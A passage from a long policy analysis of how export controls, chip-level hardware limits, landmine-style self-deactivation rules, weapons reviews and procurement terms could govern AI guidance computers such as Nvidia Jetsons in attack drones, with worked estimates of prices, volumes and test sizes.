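Nvidia says it cannot track its products once customers resell them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, telling senators it was "nearly impossible" for a chip company to know its end users (Gioino, 2026, *‘You don’t make Uncrustables’*). This is hard to accept without qualification for data-centre processors, which are sold in large orders to buyers who need buildings and power supplies for them. It is more plausible for a Jetson, which a student can order online. Even so, Nvidia knows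 its distributors and can ask them about an unusual order.

### What the controls did to prices and volumes

We can't tell from any of this how many boards Russia would have bought without the controls, or at what price. Economists have tried to estimate this for electronics in general, using customs records.

The KSE Institute and a group of sanctions experts led by Andriy Yermak and Michael McFaul published the best-known early estimate in January 2024, in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*. They estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", meaning goods whose customs codes were then on the priority list, between January and October 2023. That was only 10% less than in a comparable period before the sanctions. Imports had fallen steeply in the spring of 2022, then recovered as traders found routes through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab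 Emirates. Imports of a wider group of components that Russia's arms industry needs were still down by almost 29%.

The 10% drop in the KSE figures does not necessarily mean the controls failed, because the figures are in dollars. A country that pays more for each chip can spend nearly as much as before and receive far fewer chips.

In 2025, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the average price of controlled goods sold from China to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while the price of the same kinds of goods sold from China to other countries rose by 9%. For example, the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76%, but the volume fell by 13%, so the price per unit roughly doubled.

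Prices of controlled goods were 9% above their 2021 level for other buyers and 87% above it for Russia. A fixed Russian budget would therefore buy about 42% fewer goods than it would at the prices others paid (1.09/1.87 ≈ 0.58). That is a substantial cost, even though goods plainly still get through the controls. It probably falls first on civilian buyers, because the Russian state can give weapons factories priority.

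Pressure on banks also reduced trade for a time. In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, found in *Behind the Scenes* (2024) that China's monthly exports of priority goods to Russia peaked at more than $600 million that month and fell to about half that by spring. Part of the drop may have been a return to normal after an unusually high month.

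Delay is harder to measure because customs records show when a shipment crossed the border, not when it was ordered. In 2024, Russian importers complained that payments to Chinese suppliers took weeks or were returned. Ukrainian manufacturers reported late deliveries under China's controls, which makes similar delays in Russia plausible but doesn't show how long they were.

No customs study isolates edge computers, and smuggled or mislabelled goods may not appear in the data. Still, price increases on other controlled goods give a rough idea of what a control that some buyers evade could do. If a $305 Jetson kit carried the same premium that Russian buyers paid on those goods, it would cost about $523. The extra $218 would add less than 4% to the price of a $6,000 weapon like the Hornet, but almost half to the price of a $450 FPV drone. The increase would most affect makers of the cheapest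 drones, who can also most easily switch to a weaker board.

### The Jetson proposal of November 2026

At the end of November 2026, reports appeared that Washington might put export controls on Jetsons themselves. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) says that officials were considering tighter rules but had not decided which models, if any, to include. The Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin were among the models that could be affected. The short article names neither an official nor an original report, so it is weak evidence of how serious the idea is. It also doesn't specify a destination, though it presents the possible controls as an extension of the dispute over China's access to AI chips.

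The most important part of the proposal is which destinations it covers. Exports to Russia already need a licence, so a new rule could hinder Russian weapons makers only if it covered the countries where their suppliers buy. A control on sales to China would affect companies such as Leetop, along with every Chinese firm that makes warehouse robots.

The Senate hearing a few days later did little to clarify this. The committee's notice did not list the Jetson proposal, according to EconoTimes. Most of the questions on chips concerned whether Nvidia's most powerful data-centre products had reached China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Huang's (2026) written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, does not mention Jetsons, robots or Russia. In it, Huang does admit that "no company alone can stop smuggling", which applies more strongly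 to small boards than to large ones.

The senators did discuss the military use of chips, but for training AI models rather than running them inside weapons. Gioino describes how Jim Banks and Bernie Moreno, both Republicans, raised a CNBC report about 16 Nvidia A800 chips in China. A Chinese satellite company had reportedly used them to train a model that finds aircraft, ships and military targets in satellite pictures. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had bought one of the company's satellites, and leaked Iranian records indicate that the Guard used it to watch American bases before and after strikes in March 2026. China's foreign ministry has called the report on those records untrue. The United States placed the A800 under export controls in 2023, and nobody has established whether the company bought its chips before or after that.

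In that case the chips trained a model on the ground, which is the use the data-centre rule is meant to restrict. A Jetson in a drone runs an already trained model. Moreno asked whether the defence department should review Nvidia's chips before they go abroad, and Huang answered that there are "always unintended tradeoffs". Such a review might be manageable for large orders of data-centre processors, but for boards that cost a few hundred dollars it would mean checking an enormous number of small sales.

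The next chance for an official answer is 17 December, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department writes the export rules, is due before the same committee. Nvidia is widening its own restrictions on foreign chip sales without waiting for those rules, CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026).

### How many boards a weapons programme needs

Take the higher estimate for the Russian drone with a Jetson, 50 launches a day, and assume one module in each:

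50 × 365 = 18,250 modules a year.

A supply of 18,250 kits a year is about 350 a week. At the $305 that Renney and colleagues paid for a single kit, a year's supply would cost about $5.6 million. Nvidia doesn't publish how many Jetsons it sells, but Raspberry Pi sold about seven million boards and modules in 2024, and this order would be roughly 0.25 per cent of that. Split among several resellers, it would look like purchases by a few medium-sized robotics companies.

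Customs officers would have to seize a very large share of shipments to stop such a programme. If they caught half, the buyers would need to order 36,500 modules to receive 18,250, at an effective price of $610 for each one that arrived. If they caught nine in ten, the order would rise to 182,500 and the effective price to $3,050, which would make the programme expensive and the orders conspicuous. Nobody enforcing controls on small electronics comes near that rate.

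Export controls on these boards are better at slowing mass production than at preventing a trial or a small specialised force. If a country that makes about 4.5 million drones a year, as Ukraine does, put an edge computer in one out of ten, it would need 450,000 computers a year, or more than 6% of Raspberry Pi's annual sales. Distributors would notice that demand, and a shortage or price rise would affect thousands of weapons.

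### The case for a control and the case against it

Supporters of a control can point out that a Jetson is harder to replace than a motor or a camera. A company that switches has to revise its software, adapt its models to the new chip and retest everything, and the Chinese alternatives may be slower, according to EconoTimes. The foreign-availability argument that the Commerce Department used when it eased controls on civilian drones is therefore weaker here. Price data for other goods also suggest that even an imperfect control could do some good.

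Export controls would mainly burden people who have nothing to do with weapons. Nvidia cut the price of its Orin Nano kit to $249 in December 2024 and promoted it to students, hobbyists and developers. A university that wants 30 kits for a robotics course can afford them but may not have anyone who knows how to apply for an export licence. Robotics firms outside the United States would have a reason to design their products without Nvidia parts from the start, as Ukrainian drone makers did to avoid Chinese parts. As more of these firms switched to Chinese chips, Chinese chipmakers would have more money to improve their products, and the controls would achieve less after a few years.

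Lowering the speed threshold would be the worst way to control small AI computers. A limit of 268 would be just low enough to cover the Orin Nano, but it would also cover ordinary office laptops. Microsoft requires the AI processor in laptops it brands as Copilot+ to perform at least 40 trillion operations a second, which gives a score of 320 at 8 bits. The limit would still miss the Raspberry Pi Zero 2 that runs NORDA Dynamics' targeting software. A rule that names particular products and destinations would avoid the laptops, though officials would have to update it whenever a new board came out.

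The effect of a Jetson control would also depend on the kind of weapon. Terminal guidance can run on a board far weaker than a Jetson, so makers could replace the Jetson at little cost. Navigating by landmarks while searching for targets takes more computing power, and the V2U, a drone that does both, uses a Jetson. A control would therefore hamper autonomous weapons more than guided ones, which is what many of its supporters would want. But Russia appears to build far fewer autonomous drones. These would need only a few hundred modules a week, which is about the quantity that export controls are worst at stopping.

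## Limits built into chips and drones

Export controls stop working once a board has been smuggled across the border, but a limit built into the board would stay with it through every resale and into the weapon. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or device that reports on or restricts its use. The name is slightly misleading, because software often does much of the reporting or restricting.

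### Four kinds of limit

Some mechanisms report where a device is. A drone can broadcast its satellite position by radio. A data-centre chip has no satellite antenna, so researchers propose timing its messages. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only this chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the question was sent, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area.

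Other devices run only signed software. The maker signs each approved program with a secret digital key, and the chip checks the signature before running it. The signature shows only who approved the program, so the chip will run software that picks its own targets if the holder of the key has signed it.

A renewable licence is a permission that expires. The chip slows down or stops unless the issuer keeps sending new licences.

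Geofencing keeps a drone out of forbidden areas, such as airports. The drone uses satellite navigation to check its position against a stored map of these areas, and it will not take off or fly inside them.

| Limit | Network access | Physical possession | Unit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | A data link, or a receiver near enough to pick up the broadcast | The owner leaves the reporting software or transmitter alone | Little per device, but staff must follow up missing reports |
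| Signed software | Only for updates | The owner cannot bypass the check | Little, since many chips already have the feature |
| Renewable licence | Regular contact with the issuer | The owner cannot bypass the check | Secure circuits, and a licensing service that runs for years |
| Geofencing | Satellite navigation and occasional map updates | The owner keeps the maker's software | Little on a drone that already has satellite navigation |

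### What is workable in a data centre

The most systematic assessment so far is *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) by Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester. It rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative.

Checking a chip's location by timing its messages needs engineering work but no fundamental research. An earlier study that Ansari cites estimates that several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, says the method has already been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 processors. The H100 also checks signatures on its own basic software, though Nvidia added that feature to protect customers who share a machine.

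Renewable licences enforced by the chip still require research. In one design, a processor drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ansari reports estimates that the most ambitious on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use, or five and a half to eight years in total. Switching chips off remotely is also politically speculative, because it would give the few countries that control chip production, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computers.

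All these ratings depend on who is trying to get round the limit. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. A limit works against a firm if breaking it is more expensive than complying. For states, Ansari's standard is that inspectors should be able to tell afterwards if a government has tampered with the limit, as in nuclear inspections.

### Why a computer in a weapon is different

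Checking a chip's location by timing its signals is harder for drones than for data centres, which are always online. Armies put computers in drones because the radio link may fail, and a drone that transmitted its position in flight would also help the enemy find it. The check could take place in the workshop before launch, where there may be an internet connection, but timing can only distinguish places that are far apart, such as Shenzhen and Texas. It could not distinguish a Ukrainian brigade's workshop from a Russian one 20 kilometres away across the front. The signals' round trips would differ by at most 40 kilometres, or about 0.13 milliseconds, and delays on an ordinary mobile connection vary by more than that from one message to the next.

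Renewable licences also suit these weapons poorly because the weapons do not last long. A data-centre processor works for years and would need many renewals, but an attack drone may fly only once, a few weeks after somebody bought its computer. A licence short enough to expire before that flight would also expire on computers that schools and robotics firms still had in storage.

The most important difference is probably physical possession. A cloud company has an address, wants Nvidia to keep supplying it and can let auditors in. A weapons workshop owns its boards, works on them every day and answers to nobody who would check them. Owners with physical access can often remove limits of this kind. Ansari warns that security features that hold up in data centres may not hold up in small devices, and cites researchers who keep finding flaws in the embedded versions. Evidence of tampering is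 also of little use if it is destroyed when the weapon explodes.

Ansari makes one point in favour of limits inside the chip. Even a state that can defeat such a limit in a laboratory cannot easily repeat the work on thousands of chips. A well-made lock could therefore be a real obstacle to mass production. But anyone who found a flaw in the lock's software could use it on every board. The millions of small computers already in shops and drawers have no such lock.

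Following up failed location checks on small boards would cost far more than running the servers. Spread over the seven million boards that Raspberry Pi sold in 2024, $1 million for location servers would come to 14 cents each. But suppose one device in a thousand fails its check for an innocent reason, such as a broken connection. A hundred thousand data-centre processors would produce 100 enquiries, while seven million small boards would produce 7,000, most of them about hobby projects. An investigator could hardly justify spending a day on a missing $15 Raspberry Pi Zero 2, as they could for a processor worth tens of thousands of dollars.

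Hardware limits also need a market with few suppliers. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced processors, and Ansari treats this concentration as a condition for the whole approach. A buyer who does not want a locked Jetson, however, can look for an unlocked Chinese board. Finally, several of the mechanisms in the taxonomy count or verify the operations used to train a model. A drone's computer does not train models, so these mechanisms would have nothing to measure.

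### Nvidia's tracking and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia long resisted building limits into its products. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ...", because hackers could use them too. The argument serves Nvidia's interests, but it is a good one for weapons. An army whose drones all contained the same off-switch would have to worry that the enemy might find it. It might also worry that the country controlling the switch would use it, much as the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025.

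On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its processors must use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia describes it as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for Commerce Department audits. The tool, which was optional when Nvidia first presented it, covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the new measures are a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

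The measures do not cover edge computers. Fleet Intelligence relies on a small program that streams data from the customer's server to Nvidia's cloud, and Nvidia's technical description lists only data-centre products. Full verification that a chip is unaltered works on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The Jetson Thor also uses the Blackwell design, so a version for robots may be technically possible. But the new duty falls on cloud companies, so it does not cover a workshop that buys a Jetson from a reseller.

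Congress has been working on a legal requirement since the spring of 2025. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced that May, focuses on tracking. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recounts his claim from an interview in MIT Technology Review.

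None of this would have much effect on weapons with onboard AI, because the bill's drafters deliberately left small computers out. The Senate bill published by the U.S. Congress defines the covered chips mainly by the export classes for advanced processors, and a Jetson Orin scores far too low for those. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft explicitly excludes consumer hardware and edge devices. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version for the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* does not direct the commerce secretary to require tracking for chips or computers "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". It also does not direct the secretary to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to the hardware. The secretary would keep any powers that other laws already give, so the amendment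 does not forbid a separate rule for edge computers.

Congress may soon pass some version of the act. The negotiated defence bill, released on 8 December, includes it and was due to go to both chambers for a final vote, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert who compared two drafts, Rehman (2026) notes that the deadline for basic tracking grew from 180 days to a year, which would be December 2027 if the act became law this month.

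### What civilian drone rules achieved

Regulators have more experience with limits on civilian drones than on chips. The best-known limit is Remote ID, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted in January 2021. A drone with Remote ID continuously broadcasts an identification number, its position and speed, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to a name. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA delayed penalties until March 2024 because the add-on transmitters for older drones were scarce.

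Remote ID gives every compliant drone something like a number plate, but police have used it less than the FAA hoped. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in June 2024 that many local police forces knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had no timetable for giving them quick access to owners' names. The rule also relies on hobbyists who build drones from parts to add a transmitter or fly at an approved site, which an integrator building a weapon from the same parts will not do.

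The war in Ukraine showed that no soldier would leave such a transmitter on, because a signal that helps police find a careless hobbyist can also help enemy artillery find a soldier. DJI drones were already broadcasting similar information before Remote ID became compulsory, and DJI sold a receiver called AeroScope to police forces and airports. In 2022 Ukrainian officials complained that Russian forces were using AeroScope to find Ukrainian drone pilots.

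DJI used geofencing to limit where its drones could fly, though no American law required it to. In 2013 the company began programming its drones with no-fly zones around airports, and it later added prisons, power stations and other sensitive sites. Pilots with permission to fly in a zone could ask DJI to unlock it.

In January 2025 DJI gave up geofencing in the United States, as it already had in much of Europe. Its app now shows the FAA's restricted areas and warns the pilot, who can dismiss the warning and take off. DJI argued that responsibility belongs with the pilot and that the FAA had never asked manufacturers for geofencing. Four days before the change, a drone had torn a hole in the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles fires. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the decision and said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had made aviation safer.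 It plausibly kept some pilots from flying near airports by mistake, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody records the flights it prevented. The FAA was still receiving more than 100 reports of drones near airports every month.

Geofencing was less effective in war. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked DJI to block the drones that Russian forces were using in Ukraine. DJI answered that it could not switch off individual drones, but could block its products across the whole country if Kyiv formally asked. That would have hurt the Ukrainian army, which relied on the same drones, because a geofence applies to both sides. Satellite navigation is also unreliable near the front, and an army will not buy a drone programmed not to fly without it.

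### A lock that the army wants

According to Velhan, The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance module works only with Ukrainian systems, so Russian forces cannot use a captured module on their own drones. Neither the company nor the army has publicly explained how the restriction works, and no outside test has confirmed that it does.

If the report is right, this lock avoids most of the problems described above. The Ukrainian brigade that owns the module has no reason to remove the lock, which keeps a captured weapon from being used against the brigade. The only people who want to break it are Russian engineers, who have to work with whatever modules survive a crash or are left in an abandoned position. They would gain little by breaking it, since Russia can build or buy other guidance computers. A lock that a determined owner could break within a year may therefore be good enough for this purpose.

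The lock controls who can use the module but not what it attacks. A Ukrainian unit could still load software that chooses its own targets if The Fourth Law, or whoever controls the lock, allowed it. A regulator could require the maker to approve only certain kinds of software, but then the army itself would have a reason to break the lock, and it would have the modules, the engineers and plenty of time to do so.

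### Mines that stop working

The closest precedent for a legal limit built into a cheap weapon concerns landmines, which resemble simple autonomous weapons and keep working after a war ends. In May 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, adopted Amended Protocol II, which requires some antipersonnel mines to disable themselves.

The protocol distinguishes two features. Self-destruction means that a mechanism blows the mine up after a set time. Self-deactivation means that an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good, so that the mine can no longer function as one. The standard requires both:

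1. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid.
2. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still functions after 120 days.

If 100,000 mines just meet the standard, 10,000 of them are left after 30 days and 100 still work after 120 days. The back-up must therefore disable at least 99% of the mines that the first mechanism missed. The 9,900 disabled mines still contain explosive, so a deminer who finds one has to treat it as live.

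The standard applies to all antipersonnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or fire from artillery, because nobody can map exactly where these land. Mines that soldiers lay by hand need the features only outside areas that are fenced, marked and guarded. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". States with large stocks of older mines could put off compliance for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998, and China, Pakistan and Russia were among those that did.

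The United States met the standard most easily, because it had been making such mines since the 1970s. Most of its scattered mines destroy themselves after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and their batteries run out within about four months. The mines did worse in the 1991 Gulf War than in tests. American forces reported using about 118,000 of them, and the Pentagon's test results implied that one in 10,000, or about 12 in all, would fail to self-destruct. The GAO reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor had found nearly 2,000 in one sector of Kuwait, which is at least 1.7% of the total. That is more than a hundred times the rate implied by the tests, though still well within the 10% that the protocol later allowed. Some of these mines may never have armed themselves, in which case the protocol would not count them.

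Compliance elsewhere is harder to establish. The parties submit annual reports and meet to discuss them, but no inspectors test mines or visit factories. Russia, whose nine-year grace period ended in December 2007, has used many kinds of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since 2022. Some have self-destruct timers. Others are older hand-laid types without timers, which the protocol permits only in fenced and guarded areas. Russian troops have left these in fields and houses and along roadsides. Most states decided that timers were not enough and banned antipersonnel mines altogether.

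Where the mine standard did work, it had advantages that limits on edge computers lack. The timer and battery in a mine need no network. An army could tamper with its mines but has little reason to, because its own soldiers may have to cross the same ground a week later. The timer adds to the price, but a government pays for it when it orders new mines, and the factory can test a sample from each batch.

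A similar rule would suit drones that land and wait for targets. Most attack drones can operate for less than an hour before their batteries run out, although the warhead remains dangerous. But both armies in Ukraine also land drones beside roads to wait for vehicles. If such a drone has its own target-recognition software, it is in effect a mine with a camera. Its maker could build in a time limit after which the software and fuse stop working.

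A maximum failure rate would be much harder to write for the choice of target than for a timer. A timer that works in 99 tests out of 100 will do about as well in a forest as in a desert, unless heat or cold affects the battery, but a recognition model trained in one may fail in the other. A treaty could set a limit of one wrong target in 1,000, but the limit would mean little unless the treaty also specified the landscape, weather and objects in the test.

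## What states can demand as buyers

An army that buys drones can specify in the contract the landscape, weather and objects to be used in testing, without waiting for a treaty. Every firm that signs must meet the same terms, whatever its size, even if a compute threshold or military exclusion exempts it from other rules. In Ukraine, few arms makers can do without the state as a customer.

Several kinds of buyers purchase drones for the Ukrainian army. KSE Institute describes a central Defence Procurement Agency, military units that sign their own contracts, and thousands of charities and volunteer foundations. A term in the agency's contracts does not bind a charity. The integrator usually signs the contract, so it has to pass the terms on to the firm that wrote the guidance software.

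A purchasing rule does more to regulate onboard AI if it requires testing the model for mistakes as well as testing the hardware, and if it requires a new review after a software update.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would forbid using the weapon in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and Russia are both parties. The United States is not, but its armed forces carry out similar reviews under their own policy.

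The reviewers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target. They can largely answer this for a rifle by examining the hardware, but for a guidance module they need test results showing how often the model picks the wrong object. Article 36 doesn't prescribe tests or set a passing standard. States don't have to publish their reviews, no international body checks them, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for conducting them.

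The article mentions only "new" weapons, but the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states in a 2006 guide to review a weapon again after modifying it. Each state decides whether retraining a weapon's model counts as a modification.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the most detailed public rules. It keeps the usual American definition of an autonomous weapon and defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. It explicitly classes terminal guidance as semi-autonomous.

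Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. These officials check the test plans or results, the legal review, and whether the design leaves commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment". Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review, nor do some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles. But autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both go through realistic tests, including tests of the AI, however the department buys them. The directive sets no maximum error rate.

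The directive also requires "appropriate" further testing of changes made after the first round of operational tests. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from those officials approved. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a model with new data, which lets an army correct mistakes but also makes it easier to add new kinds of target.

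The word "intended" is a weak point. A weapon with a declared autonomous mode needs the senior review, but a weapon with the same ability may not if its army chooses not to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, notes that armies field some weapons as semi-autonomous only as a matter of policy, although the weapons could operate without an operator. Its example is the Altius, a drone that can recognise and track targets by itself, made by the American company Anduril. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

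The directive also lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type of tank. Just Security gives a hypothetical example in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spots it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The department has not explained whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. The propane tanks at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia raise a similar doubt, because they could count as a discrete group that the Russian operators had selected. The American rules would then treat that drone as semi-autonomous.

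Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, which the deputy secretary of defence can grant when there is urgent military need. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in the use of armed drones.

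### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September. The summary also suggests that the memorandum could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. There seems to be no public report of a new version, so suppliers and critics still have only the 2023 text to go by.

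The memorandum also directs defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A guidance-software firm could then no longer send soldiers a major update unannounced. But this requirement does not itself require the modified system to be retested, and it doesn't cover changes soldiers make themselves. Under the memorandum, companies must also be unable to disable a system or prevent its use, which would rule out most locks that a maker controls.

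States can use their purchasing power to remove limits as well as impose them. Trump's national security AI memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, describe this requirement as a response to the dispute with Anthropic, and note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. A small supplier that wanted to forbid the use of its weapons against people would risk losing its contract.

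Congress has considered stricter terms. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the defence bill would write the existing review process into law, set test criteria, and create a repository of failures and near misses. Weapons would also have to record how they selected their targets, which is difficult for a drone that destroys its computer on impact. The office that would judge the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The committee finished its draft in June, and the bill that negotiators released in December may differ.

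### Parts, stock numbers and points

American purchasing rules for small drones have dealt more with where the parts come from than with how accurately the AI identifies targets. A December 2019 law bars the defence department from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or operating software, with some exceptions. Congress later extended the ban to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon's Blue UAS list, begun in 2020, names drones that comply and have passed a cybersecurity check. Neither the law nor the list measures how often a model mistakes a tractor for a tank. It is also unclear how the ban on operating software applies to a detector that an American firm has retrained from an open-weight Chinese model.

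The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, begun in late 2025 to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones, comes closer to testing the software. Military operators fly competing drones, and the makers with the best results get orders. These trials show whether a drone usually works, but finding rare mistakes takes far more flights. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon also ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. That manager could choose to apply the same test terms to many contracts.

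In Ukraine, a maker needs the defence ministry to "codify" a drone, or enter it in a catalogue of military supplies. Since December 2024, the maker has also needed the certificate and expert assessment that slowed purchases. These approvals apply to a model of drone. No published Ukrainian rule appears to limit how often a drone may select the wrong target or to require a new approval after its AI is retrained.

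Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, gives developers grants and helps them test their products with the army. Units that confirm strikes on video earn points, which they can spend in Brave1's online shop. This quickly rewards the makers of modules that hit their targets. But a unit has little reason to submit a video of a drone that hit the wrong thing, and a drone that has lost its link may send no video at all.

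Some makers also advertise compliance with NATO standards. In June 2025 the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones announced that its guidance module had been "codified to meet NATO standards", the Kyiv Post reported. The company gave a range of 500 metres for stationary targets and 150 metres for moving ones, and an accuracy of up to one metre, but no rate of misidentification. NATO codification gives an item a 13-digit stock number so allied armies can order the same part, but it does not certify how well the part works. NATO has airworthiness standards for drones, but apparently no public standard for how often a guidance module may choose the wrong object.

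| Tool | Tests the model's mistakes? | New review after an update? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Only if the state's reviewers ask for results | The state decides |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, but sets no maximum error rate | Further tests; senior review only for autonomous weapons with substantial changes |
| American rules on component origin | No | Only if the origin of the software changes |
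| Ukrainian approval | No published limit on wrong targets | No published requirement |
| NATO stock number | No | No |

### From vehicles to people

Suppose an army approves a guidance module in March for attacks on vehicles. In April the maker retrains the model to recognise people and sends out the new version. The camera, computer and price stay the same, so an inspector would have to run the module to notice the change.

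The legal problem is now much harder. A model that recognises people will detect civilians, medics, the wounded and surrendering soldiers, all of whom the law of war protects, as readily as soldiers who are fighting. The visible difference may be an armband or raised hands, which a small camera can easily miss at a few hundred metres.

A careful state would carry out a new weapons review under Article 36. Under the American directive, the module is still semi-autonomous if a pilot marks each person. The new file then needs further tests and a legal review of the modification, but not a review by the three senior officials. If the module selects people by itself, it should go back to those officials before development and again before fielding, because its intended targets have changed. In Ukraine, the published rules would not clearly stop a brigade from installing the file the same afternoon.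 A check on the origin of the parts would give the same result as in March.

A buyer could close this gap by approving a particular file instead of a module. The contract would record the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. Altering even one number in the model would change the code. The contract would also list the kinds of object the army had approved as targets. Soldiers could check the fingerprint before installing an update. Correcting an error in the target list might need only a short test, but adding people to it would need a full review.

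### What 3,000 trials can show

Tests of rare mistakes need large numbers. Suppose the module picks the wrong target at a rate *p*, and each trial is independent of the others. The probability of no mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a module with that rate would have only a 5% chance of making no mistakes:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

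Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, or about 4,700 if there is one mistake. Even a module that makes one mistake in 3,000 trials on average, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without one. By the same arithmetic, the ten TFL-1 launches that all hit their targets are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

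If every trial destroyed a $450 drone, 3,000 trials would cost $1.35 million. That is less than 3% of the reported value of Auterion's contract for 33,000 modules, but more than 13 times the revenue of a firm that sells 1,000 modules at $100 each. A firm that repeated the whole test after each monthly model update would spend about $16 million a year.

Testers can save most of the drones by breaking off each attack before impact or by running the model on recorded video. But 3,000 frames from one flight are not 3,000 independent trials, because they show the same lorry in the same light. Test results hold only for conditions like those tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics. Repeated tuning can also fit a model too closely to the place where engineers test it. A buyer would need to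 run separate trials for snow and summer fields and keep some test images secret from the maker.

### Whether an army at war can wait

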